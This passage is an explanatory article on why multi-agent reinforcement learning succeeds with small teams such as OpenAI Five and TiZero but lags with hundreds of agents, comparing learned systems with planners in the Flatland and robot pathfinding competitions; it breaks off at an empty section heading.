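# Why multi-agent reinforcement learning works for small teams but lags in large populations

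## What multi-agent reinforcement learning is, and what counts as a large population

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this to several decision-makers, or agents, that act in one environment and affect each other. The agents may be footballers in a video game, traffic signals in a city or robots in a warehouse. In games with about ten players, agents trained this way have beaten champion human teams. With hundreds or thousands of agents, the results are weaker or depend on strong assumptions about the problem. This is partly because of the mathematics of learning and partly because the meaning of "many agents" varies a good deal between papers.

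### One agent learning by trial and error

A single learner is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) lists the parts of this model: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state s might include its position, its battery level and which parts of the floor are dirty, and the action a is a direction to move in. After each action, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and the robot receives a reward r, such as one point for each patch of dirt it collects.

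A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. The learner seeks a policy with the highest expected return. It does not know the transition probabilities or the reward function in advance and must learn from sampled experience, which is the main difference from classical optimal control.

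Most of the algorithms that matter here are policy-gradient methods. The policy is a neural network with weights θ, and training moves θ in the direction that raises expected return. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a common estimator of that direction as the average, over sampled steps, of

∇θ log π(a | s) × Adv(s, a).

The gradient term is the change in weights that would make the chosen action more likely. The advantage, Adv, measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. The update makes actions that did better than average more likely and those that did worse less likely.

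A second network, the critic, supplies the average. The critic V(s) predicts the return from state s, and a common estimate of the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the critic predicts 10 points from the present state, and the robot collects 1 point and moves to a state from which the critic predicts 12. The advantage at γ = 0.99 is 1 + 11.88 − 10 = 2.88, so the update makes that move more likely. Because the critic plays no part in choosing actions, engineers can discard it once training ends, and several multi-agent methods rely on this.

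### Adding agents

With several agents, the next state and the rewards depend on every agent's action. The general model is the stochastic game, in which N agents choose actions simultaneously, forming a joint action **a** = (a₁, …, a_N). The environment moves from state s to s′ with probability T(s, **a**, s′), and agent i receives its own reward Rᵢ(s, **a**). In the partially observable version, agent i receives an observation oᵢ instead of s, such as the floor within range of its sensors.

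The agents' reward functions determine whether a game is cooperative, competitive or mixed. Agents cooperate when their reward functions are identical and compete when one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed games, such as traffic, involve both cooperation and competition. The usual solution for competitive and mixed games is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

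Much of the research on teams uses the cooperative, partially observed case, which has the unwieldy name of decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the set of N agents.
- S is the set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states.
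- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, and a joint action takes one from each set.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under joint action **a**.
- R(s, **a**) is a single reward that the whole team shares.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each joint observation after joint action **a** leads to state s′.
- H is the number of steps in an episode and γ is the discount factor.

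Compared with the stochastic game, the change of substance is that R has lost its subscript.

Each agent has a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where hᵢ is the history of its own actions and observations. The joint policy is the product of these, π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × π_N(a_N | h_N), and the goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return. The product form rules out any policy in which one agent's choice depends on something that only another agent has seen.

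Histories matter because a single observation can be poor evidence. In a standard test problem that Amato describes, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agents can either listen, which is unreliable, or open a door. Hearing the tiger on the left ten times in a row is much better evidence than hearing it once, but a policy that depends only on the latest observation cannot distinguish the two cases. If every agent could see the full state, the problem would become an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the joint actions.

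The policy gradient carries over to teams with one change. Agent i still adjusts its own weights along ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), but the multiplier is now Q(**h**, **a**), the team's expected return when it takes joint action **a** after joint history **h**. Working out how much agent i contributed to that return is the credit assignment problem.

### Who knows what during training

A fully central system has one controller that reads every agent's observations and picks the joint action, both during and after training. It can use any single-agent algorithm, but it needs constant, fast communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with N. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds that central learning needs one scalar reward for the whole group, which may not exist when the agents' interests differ.

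Independent learning is the opposite extreme, in which each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. This is simple, and it works even where no simulator is available for joint training. But the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing (non-stationarity). Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) note in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that independent learners lose convergence guarantees for this reason.

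The most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution. The agents learn with information they will not have later, such as each other's observations or the true state, and then act on their own histories alone. Training typically takes place in a simulator, where this information is available, according to Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The idea has loose boundaries, and Amato knows of no formal definition. In its best-known form, the critic takes in every agent's history, while each policy πᵢ takes in only that agent's own history hᵢ, and the critic is not used during execution.

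Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) found in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a central critic is not strictly beneficial, even though it is better informed. Amato gives reasons for and against using one. Its estimates stay more stable as teammates change their policies, but they also vary with the teammates' actions, which adds noise to each agent's update. The critic also becomes harder to train as the number of agents grows. The choice of information matters too. In the tiger problem, a critic that receives only the true state assigns no value to listening, because listening does not move the tiger.

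### Shared networks, PPO, IPPO and MAPPO

Under parameter sharing, all agents run copies of one network, and every agent's experience updates the same weights. The copies can still behave differently because they receive different observations. Designers often also add an agent's ID number to its input so that it can specialise. Cui and colleagues describe parameter sharing as one way to handle large numbers of agents, even when the number changes while the system runs.

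The algorithm inside that network is often PPO, a policy-gradient method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It addresses a practical weakness of policy gradients: a batch of experience is a reliable guide only near the policy that collected it, and one oversized step can ruin a good policy. PPO takes the ratio ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) for each sampled action and maximises the average of

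min( ρ × Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Adv ),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set ε to 0.2. At that setting, if an action had probability 0.10 and turned out well, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the probability passes 0.12. If the action turned out badly, the objective stops rewarding further decreases below 0.08.

IPPO, or independent PPO, trains each agent with PPO, using a critic that receives only local observations. MAPPO, or multi-agent PPO, gives the critic global information. The word "independent" is misleading because implementations of IPPO normally share one network among all the agents. This requires central training, so Amato counts IPPO as centralised training with decentralised execution.

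In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) compared MAPPO and IPPO on 23 maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. They found very similar win rates on most maps. The gap was widest on the map with the most agents, 27 marines against 30, where MAPPO won 93.8% of games with the better of its two critic designs and IPPO won 69.5%. This one result is weak evidence against the worry that central critics are the first thing to fail as teams grow.

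### Four things that go by the name of "many agents"

A statement that some system has 1,000 agents can describe four quite different situations.

A controller that moves many units is one agent, just as a chess player who starts with sixteen pieces is one player. Fully centralized systems work this way. Adding units makes the controller's decision larger, but there is still one policy and one learner.

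A large population may also consist of many copies of one trained policy. A manufacturer that sells 10,000 robot vacuum cleaners with the same software trains the policy once and copies it, so additional copies pose no new learning problem. Teams with shared parameters are in the same position after training. During training they are an intermediate case, because many agents gather experience and one set of weights learns from it. Neural MMO, a simulated survival world described in *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026), allows another mixture. Researchers can group agents into species, and the agents in each species share policy weights, so the number of learners is the number of species, regardless of population size.

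In the full multi-agent problem, many policies learn at once. For example, when a bridge closes, thousands of commuters try new routes. Each commuter's best route depends on which routes the others take, and the others are still experimenting too.

Lastly, many instances of a model may run in parallel without joint training. Someone who opens 100 chat sessions to translate the 100 chapters of a book is in a sense using 100 agents, but none of them learned to work with the others. Such instances may also exchange messages. Smallville, a sandbox town that Geng and colleagues include among their multi-agent environments, has 25 characters that all run on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo and talk to each other in ordinary language. Their behaviour changes as they interact, but the model was not trained with a shared reward to play the 25 characters as a team.

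Success with 10,000 copies of one policy is weak evidence that 10,000 separate learners would converge to sensible behavior. When a study reports a number of agents, it helps to know how many separate sets of weights changed during training and whether an agent's reward depended on the others' actions.

### Why the count alone is a poor measure

Geng and colleagues argue that how hard it is to scale up depends on the number of agents, how strongly they rely on each other, how much they need to communicate and how much their abilities differ. This is why some benchmarks with few agents are harder to scale than others with more.

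If 1,000 robot vacuum cleaners work in 1,000 separate flats, each flat's next state depends only on its own robot, and the total reward is the sum of 1,000 separate rewards. The best joint policy is then the best policy for each flat, so the task amounts to 1,000 single-agent problems. By contrast, suppose five robots must lift a piano together, each has ten possible grips, and only one combination of grips works. There are 10⁵ combinations, so robots that explore at random succeed about once in 100,000 tries. If failed lifts are also penalised, each robot may learn to leave the piano alone long before all five happen to choose the right grips. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues discuss this problem as relative overgeneralisation, in which agents settle on a poor joint action because the good one is rewarded only when everyone takes part.

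Cui and colleagues warn that broadcast messages can flood agents with irrelevant information, which limits broadcast communication in large systems. Parameter sharing is also less convenient when agents differ. Yu and colleagues used a shared network wherever agents had the same kinds of observations and actions, but trained separate networks for a task that pairs a speaker with a listener.

The StarCraft results also show that difficulty is only loosely related to the number of agents. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, IPPO and MAPPO both won 100% of games with 25 marines on each side. With five marines against six, IPPO won 87.5% and MAPPO at best 89.1%. The smaller team is also outnumbered, so this is not a clean comparison. Still, an outnumbered team has less room for badly coordinated moves, which is a form of interdependence.

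There is no agreed number at which a population becomes large. Cui and colleagues say that multi-agent learning typically performs well with "few to dozens" of agents, and that common benchmarks use ten or fewer. Geng and colleagues list StarCraft tasks with 2 to 27 agents, football tasks with 2 to 11, and an experiment with 2,510 traffic signals in a simulator called CityFlow. A sensible threshold is hundreds of agents, which is well beyond the standard team games. The 2,510 signals exceed that threshold but may not make a hard multi-agent problem, because the queue at one junction depends mainly on the junctions next to it.

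## Results with one agent and with small teams

Reinforcement learning has its strongest record where there is only one policy to train. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how reinforcement learning, combined with search, enabled programs to surpass the best human players at chess and Go. Although these are two-player games, training usually needs only one network because the program learns by self-play, against current or past copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

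*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained by self-play for an online strategy game in which players capture territory on a partly hidden map. The agent learned without human demonstrations or extra rewards for intermediate goals. Over two months it held first place on the public one-against-one ladder and beat the strongest human players. The paper's simulator also supports two-against-two and free-for-all games, but the paper leaves learning in those settings to future work.

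Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, mainly to improve reasoning. The model writes a solution to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answer, and the model receives a reward if the answer is right. The model is again a single learner, and the correct answers stay the same as it improves, whereas a footballer's best move changes as teammates and opponents improve.

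The best-known results with teams date from 2018 to 2021, and the fullest account of one concerns a team of five.

### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a square map. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the AI company OpenAI trained a team called OpenAI Five to play the game.

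A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 steps per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. At each step, a hero's network received about 16,000 values describing the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. Players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units, so a team must guess what its opponents are doing out of sight.

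OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International, a championship tournament, in August 2018. On April 13, 2019, a later version beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, becoming the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. Later that month OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that the human players quit, but without those games the rate is still 99.0%. The 42 defeats came from 29 teams.

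Training ran for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² operations. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs processed batches of 2,949,120 time steps, with each step containing the decisions of five heroes. In smaller tests of early training, training with a batch eight times larger reached the same skill in about 40% as many updates, so it used about three times as much computing.

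Much of the total compute went to development. The researchers kept changing the network, its observations and the version of the game while training continued, and they carried the old weights over more than twenty times. They then trained a second agent from scratch on the finished setup. This training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the original.

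OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2 with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without the items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy, which abilities to improve and where to send the courier that delivers items. The network received game data directly, whereas people have to read a screen and click through menus. OG had won its title at a broader game than the one it lost to OpenAI Five, although the restricted version was still very hard.

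### Why ten players were manageable

OpenAI Five had five agents on each side but only one learner. Copies of one network with about 159 million weights controlled the five heroes. Each copy had its own memory and an input that identified its hero.

The copies also had little information to exchange, because Dota 2 shares vision within a team and all five received nearly identical observations. The few differences included each unit's distance from the copy's own hero. The network pooled part of its internal representation across the five copies, so one copy could respond to something only another had observed. This is much easier than the general team problem, in which each agent must act on its own history. The copies still had to coordinate, because the heroes chose their actions simultaneously and those choices could conflict even when all five had the same information.

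Self-play provided opponents of the right strength. The current network played against itself in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%. Without the older versions, an agent can learn to beat its latest self but lose the ability to handle other styles of play. The system chose among older versions using a score that fell whenever the current agent beat them, so it gradually stopped practising against those it could beat easily.

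The researchers also made the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the opposing heroes' average reward from each hero's own. If both teams collected gold at the same rate, their gains would cancel out. Berner and colleagues hypothesise that their methods can solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. Traffic and warehouse work are not such games because they have no opposing teams.

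Winning is a sparse signal when it comes after 20,000 steps, so the designers added rewards for intermediate results. Each hero received 5 points for a win, and destroying a tower was worth between 2.25 and 4.5 points. A hero also gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold it collected and lost 1 point when it died. The designers set these values at the start, based on their knowledge of the game, and changed them little.

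In a small test, the researchers based the agent's rewards only on wins and losses. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written bot and 254 for the version that beat OG. On this scale, a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of games. The agent could learn something from the final result alone, but it needed far more experience than an agent given the intermediate rewards.

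Individual rewards create a conflict of their own, because a hero may chase gold when its team needs help elsewhere. Berner and colleagues handled this with a setting called team spirit, written τ. If hero i earns an individual reward ρᵢ, and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, the reward used in training is

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing, so ρ̄ = 1. At τ = 0, the first hero keeps all 5 points. At τ = 0.3, it receives 3.8 and each teammate receives 0.3. At τ = 1, all five receive 1 point. The team's total is always 5, and τ only changes each hero's share.

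The researchers wanted heroes to act for the team, which calls for τ = 1. But early in training a hero is still learning basic skills, and variance from its teammates' actions makes it harder to tell which of its own moves helped. They therefore started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 as the heroes improved. In short runs, τ = 0 gave the fastest progress at the beginning, but 0.5 was soon better. The researchers expected τ = 1 to be best late in training but did not run that comparison. The second agent had only reached τ = 0.8 when training stopped, so surpassing the original evidently did not require complete sharing.

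### Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already trained small teams with many separate learners. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to carry each other's flags home through randomly generated maps. Each agent received only the pixels on its own screen and could not send messages.

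The 30 agents had separate weights, and four agents of similar skill played in each training game, so each agent had a variety of teammates and opponents. Learning from wins and losses alone failed completely, so each agent also had its own internal rewards for thirteen kinds of game event, such as picking up a flag. From time to time, a weaker agent copied a stronger one's weights and reward settings and made small random changes to the settings. Because of this copying, the 30 agents were not fully independent learners.

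In a tournament with 40 human players, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. Two professional games testers won 25% of their games against a pair of agents, even after twelve hours of practice. But on a single fixed map, they studied the agents' usual routes and learned to win consistently. The agents had faster reactions at short range and hit their targets 80% of the time, against 48% for people. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents still won more often than people did.

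Thirty policies were learning, but no game included more than four of them. Each agent had to cooperate with only one partner at a time, and the rest of the population supplied variety. The result is good evidence that separate learners can train together stably, but little evidence about whether 30 agents can coordinate at once.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment had up to three agents on each team. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) placed hiders and seekers in a simulated world with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At every step, each hider gained 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite scores. Neither team was rewarded for using the objects.

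After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and within 10 million more the hiders were locking the ramps away. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to ride on top of a box to reach the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter. Each side's success gave the other a new problem to solve, so the researchers didn't have to design the next task.

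All the agents shared one policy network, and during training a critic saw the full state of the world. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own policy, the agents went through the same six stages but needed more experience, so parameter sharing was helpful but not essential at this team size. Batch size mattered more, since runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 ten-step sequences, instead of the standard 64,000, never converged.

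The agents learned to divide work, though with diminishing returns. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more than a single hider. The limited supply of boxes may account for part of the diminishing returns. The experiment has no human benchmark, because the agents played only against each other.

### Honor of Kings and football

Honor of Kings is a mobile game for two teams of five, similar to Dota 2. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that Honor of Kings has a smaller map, fewer hero skills and usually shorter games. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system that researchers at Tencent, the game's publisher, trained to play 40 heroes. The system won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against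 top-ranked members of the public. One network with shared weights controlled all the heroes.

The number of players stayed at ten, but the number of possible pairs of five-hero teams grew from 4,900,896 with 17 heroes to about 214 billion with 40. When trained on random line-ups from all 40 heroes, the system had not converged after 480 hours. The researchers then divided the heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate network on one fixed match-up in each group. A single new network learned to imitate all four, then trained on random line-ups. This took 336 hours on 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs.

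The Tencent researchers also say that OpenAI's attempt to expand from 17 to 25 heroes made training unacceptably slow. But Berner and colleagues found that a pool of 80 heroes slowed training by only about 20%. Their test covered only the early stages, when heroes are still learning skills that work in almost any team, so both findings may be right. Either way, differences between agents can make a problem harder even when the number of agents stays the same.

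*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained a larger team to play full eleven-a-side matches in the simulator Google Research Football. The system controlled the ten outfield players, and a simple script controlled the goalkeeper. The players shared one network, which took each player's ID number as an input, and a central critic evaluated the whole team. Because goals are rare, training began with weak opponents and with players placed close to the goal. It then moved through ten levels of difficulty to the full game. Players also received small extra rewards for passing and a penalty for crowding together.

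TiZero also changed how PPO limits each update. MAPPO clips the change in each agent's action probability separately. TiZero multiplies the ten players' probability ratios and clips the product, so the limit applies to the team as a whole. This performed at least as well as MAPPO in tests on other games and reduced memory use in football from 196 to 121 gigabytes. But it leaves each player less room to change as the team grows. With a limit of 1.2, ten players exceed it if each one's chosen action becomes 2% more likely, because 1.02¹⁰ is about 1.22. A hundred players would reach it with increases of less than 0.2% each.

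After 45 days of training on 800 CPUs and two GPUs, TiZero won 85% of its matches against a pool of other football programs and its own earlier versions. The strongest previous system, TiKick, won 54%. TiZero completed about 19 passes per match, compared with TiKick's seven, which suggests that teamwork contributed to the improvement. But TiZero's opponents were all programs, so its results are weaker evidence of skill than the wins over professionals in Dota 2 and Honor of Kings.

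Researchers have continued to study small groups in other settings. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Team-PSRO, a football system that outperformed other methods in four-against-four games. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies multi-agent training to racing.

### AlphaStar has many units but one controller per side

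StarCraft II seems to offer a much larger example, since a player may command hundreds of units. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the system was the first AI to reach the highest league of a major esport while playing the full game.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a single policy that controls all the units on its side, so the units are not separate agents. The policy reads a list of all the units its side can see. At each step it picks a type of order, the units that should carry it out, a target and the time of its next decision. One network makes this whole choice from about 10²⁶ possibilities. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, by contrast, each unit is an agent.

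The "multi-agent" in the paper's title refers to a league of rival players. Plain self-play can cycle through strategies, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so DeepMind trained twelve agents at once. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, learned to beat a wide range of opponents. Three others looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and the remaining six looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips.

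AlphaStar also had a considerable head start because all twelve agents began as copies of networks trained to imitate recorded human games. Imitation alone was enough to beat 84% of ranked players, and reinforcement learning then improved the agents further. AlphaStar is strong evidence that one central policy can direct a large army, but it does not test whether hundreds of separate decision-makers can learn to cooperate.

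In the table below, a learner is a separate set of policy weights that changed during training.

| System | Learners | Parameters shared? | Information shared? | Compute | Opponent beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, 5 v 5 | 1 | Yes | Yes, nearly all of it during play | About 770 petaflop/s-days | Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 |
| Capture the Flag, 2 v 2 | 30 | No, but weaker agents copied stronger ones | No | 1,920 parallel game processes | Experienced human players |
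| Hide-and-seek, up to 3 v 3 | 1 | Yes | In training, through the critic | 34 hours and 31.7 billion frames to reach the fourth of six stages | Copies of itself only |
| Honor of Kings, 5 v 5 | 4, then merged into 1 | Yes | In training, through the critic | 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs for 14 days | Professional teams, 40 of 42 matches |
| TiZero football, 10 outfield players a side | 1 | Yes | Players observe teammates and opponents; the critic sees the whole team | 2 GPUs and 800 CPUs for 45 days | Other football programs |
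| AlphaStar, 1 v 1 | 12 | No, after a common start from human games | One controller sees everything visible to its side | 32 TPUs per learner for 44 days | Rated above 99.8% of ranked human players |

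## Results as the number of agents grows

We can learn little about the effect of the number of agents by comparing OpenAI Five with a fleet of warehouse robots, because the two differ in many other ways. A better test adds agents while keeping the game and the training algorithm fixed. The clearest recent example of such a test has at most four agents.

### Craftax with more players

Craftax is a single-player survival game in which the agent explores nine randomly generated floors, gathers food and materials, makes tools and fights increasingly difficult enemies. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the game as Craftax-MA, which accepts any number of agents. Each agent observes its surroundings and its own inventory, and chooses among 53 actions. It earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, up to a total of 226.

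The researchers trained MAPPO with increasing numbers of agents, using three random seeds and one billion interactions with the game per run. They kept the settings from earlier single-agent work with PPO but ran fewer copies of the game in parallel to save memory. As the team grew, they added animals and enemies to keep the challenge consistent.

Teams of every size scored below 15% of the maximum. When the agents shared all rewards, the average return fell as the team grew. When each agent kept its own rewards, returns differed less between team sizes. Al Omari and colleagues attribute the steeper fall with shared rewards to credit assignment. If four equally good agents share all rewards, about three quarters of the reward each receives comes from the others' actions.

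Credit assignment cannot explain why returns still fell under individual rewards. Competition for resources probably explains some of the fall. As the number of agents rose, they collected food, drink and stone at lower rates. Once one agent has mined a block of stone, the others cannot mine it. So returns might have fallen somewhat even if the agents had played perfectly.

The game is also very hard for one agent. When the paper came out, the best single-agent program averaged 18% of the maximum reward. If an algorithm has barely learned to survive, its results are unlikely to show whether it can coordinate. The experiment also tested no more than four agents, so it cannot show whether returns would level off or collapse at 40.

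A second version of the game, Craftax-Coop, fixes the team at three and gives each agent a different job. Only the miner can make pickaxes, only the forager can hunt and draw water, and only the warrior can make the better swords, so the agents have to trade. MAPPO agents traded most, and the warrior learned to make swords from stone that the miner supplied. MAPPO also learned fastest at first, but it finished with a slightly lower return than IPPO and a form of Q-learning.

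Most of the fully trained agents died of hunger or thirst. Failing to collect food affects an agent many steps later, and returns rose noticeably when the researchers added a small immediate reward for keeping supplies up. Extending training from one billion to five billion steps added only 2% of the maximum reward, and by the end fewer than 2% of episodes reached the third floor. Delayed rewards and poor exploration, which also affect single agents, limit teams in Craftax well before the number of agents is large.

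### Trains that cannot reverse

A low game score may mean that the agents learned badly or that the task is hard. Multi-agent pathfinding makes it easier to tell which, because planners that do not learn can attempt the same problems by searching for routes that avoid collisions. Each agent has a start and a destination on a map, and at each step it moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two agents cannot occupy the same cell or swap places.

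In 2020 the Swiss, German and French national railways sponsored a competition based on the Flatland simulator (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, *Flatland Competition 2020*, 2021). Trains had to reach their stations on a grid of tracks as quickly as possible. They could not reverse, so two trains that met head-on blocked each other for the rest of the episode and often held up those behind them. Trains also broke down at random for 20 to 50 steps.

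Entrants could use planning or reinforcement learning. The problems became harder with each level, which added about one train at first and eight after the tenth level. Each entry had eight hours to work through as many problems as it could. The score for a problem was 1 minus the average share of the allowed time that the trains needed, so an entry whose trains took a quarter of that time on average scored 0.75.

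| Entry | Method | Total score | Trains that arrived | Problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Planning | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | PPO, with messages between trains | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 |
| Netcetera | Reinforcement learning, with central priorities | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Reinforcement learning, with traffic lights | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 |

The planner's total was 39% higher than the best learner's. It attempted more problems and also averaged more per problem, 0.82 against 0.64, even though the extra problems were among the hardest. Its method was fairly simple. It put the trains in order of priority and found each one the quickest route around those already planned. Then it repeatedly picked a group of trains, replanned their routes and kept the new routes if total travel time fell.

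On the easy levels, all four entries scored very well, apart from a few failures by MARMot-Lab-NUS. Scores began to fall around the tenth level, where the number of trains started to rise faster. The JBR_HSE team had trained its agents in relatively small environments and warned that they might perform worse in larger ones. The hardest problem Netcetera solved had 181 trains.

The learned systems also depended on hand-written rules that kept trains apart. All the leading reinforcement-learning teams limited how many trains could be on the tracks at once. JBR_HSE trained a classifier to predict whether each train would arrive, and at first let a train depart only if the predicted probability was above 92%. MARMot-Lab-NUS allowed one train at a time into each cluster of switches. These rules helped when there were many trains, partly by reducing how many interacted at once. Netcetera's team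 thought its system was too cautious and should have put more trains on the largest maps.

Laurent and colleagues attribute the planner's advantage to its ability to search the trains' combined movements centrally. The learned policies worked from a short view of the track ahead, typically one to three switches, and one deadlock could spread through the rail network.

### Ten thousand robots and one second to plan

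The League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, set larger problems. In the 2023 edition, each robot received a new destination whenever it reached its current one, and the aim was to maximise throughput, the number of destinations reached per step. Programs had one second to plan each step for up to 10,000 robots. *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning program, WPPL. It used fast priority rules to make a rough plan for the next few steps, then spent the remaining time improving the routes of small groups of robots.

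WPPL scored 9.755 out of 10, and the second-placed entry 9.502. The second- and third-placed teams also relied mainly on search. Jiang and colleagues considered reinforcement learning promising, but noted that PRIMAL2, a leading learned system, ran faster than the established planner RHCR but gave worse solutions.

Large numbers of robots cause problems for planners too. On four crowded problems, including those with 8,000 and 10,000 robots, WPPL's improved plans at first produced lower throughput than the rough plans they started from. The program planned only a few steps ahead, so it sent robots into places that later became jammed. The team fixed much of this by adding preferred directions of travel, like one-way streets. They also disabled some of the robots on some of the most crowded maps.

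Five problems from the 2024 edition all use the same map of 819 free cells, so they come close to a test in which only N changes. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) report the number of tasks completed by their own program and by No Man's Sky, one of the competition's top two entries. The runs differed in length, so the table shows tasks completed per step.

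| Robots on the map | Tasks per step, No Man's Sky | Tasks per step, Eder and colleagues' program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| 200 | 2.01 | 2.26 |
| 400 | 2.98 | 3.31 |
| 700 | 2.61 | 2.79 |
| 800 | 1.58 | 2.13 |

Both programs completed the most tasks per step with 400 robots. With 800 robots, 19 cells were free, and tasks completed per step fell by 47% for No Man's Sky and 36% for the newer program. Neither program was learning during these runs, so the decline comes from congestion and the limits of planning. A fall in returns as the number of agents grows is therefore weak evidence of a learning problem unless researchers also run a planner on the same task for comparison.

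Eder and colleagues produced the newer program by giving existing planners to an AI coding agent, Codex Astra, which edited the source code, ran simulations and used the results to decide what to change. Early versions stalled after 54 tasks on the map with 800 robots. Later ones turned waiting robots to face their next move and compared possible moves through short simulations. With 800 robots, the version produced after 42 hours and about $700 of computing completed 35% more tasks than No Man's Sky. In a simulation of an industrial warehouse, a second program written in this way completed 58.9% more orders than an optimised proprietary planner. The method is automated trial and error, but it produces an ordinary planner, with no neural network choosing the robots' moves.

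The competition has grown, with 50 teams making 1,513 submissions in the 2024/5 season (Chen, 2026, *League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*). The 2026 edition introduced random delays, so a robot may not carry out a planned move on time. These delays could help learned policies that react to what is in front of them. In Flatland, breakdowns had relatively little effect on MARMot-Lab-NUS's reactive system, although it did poorly for other reasons.

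### Learners with a local view

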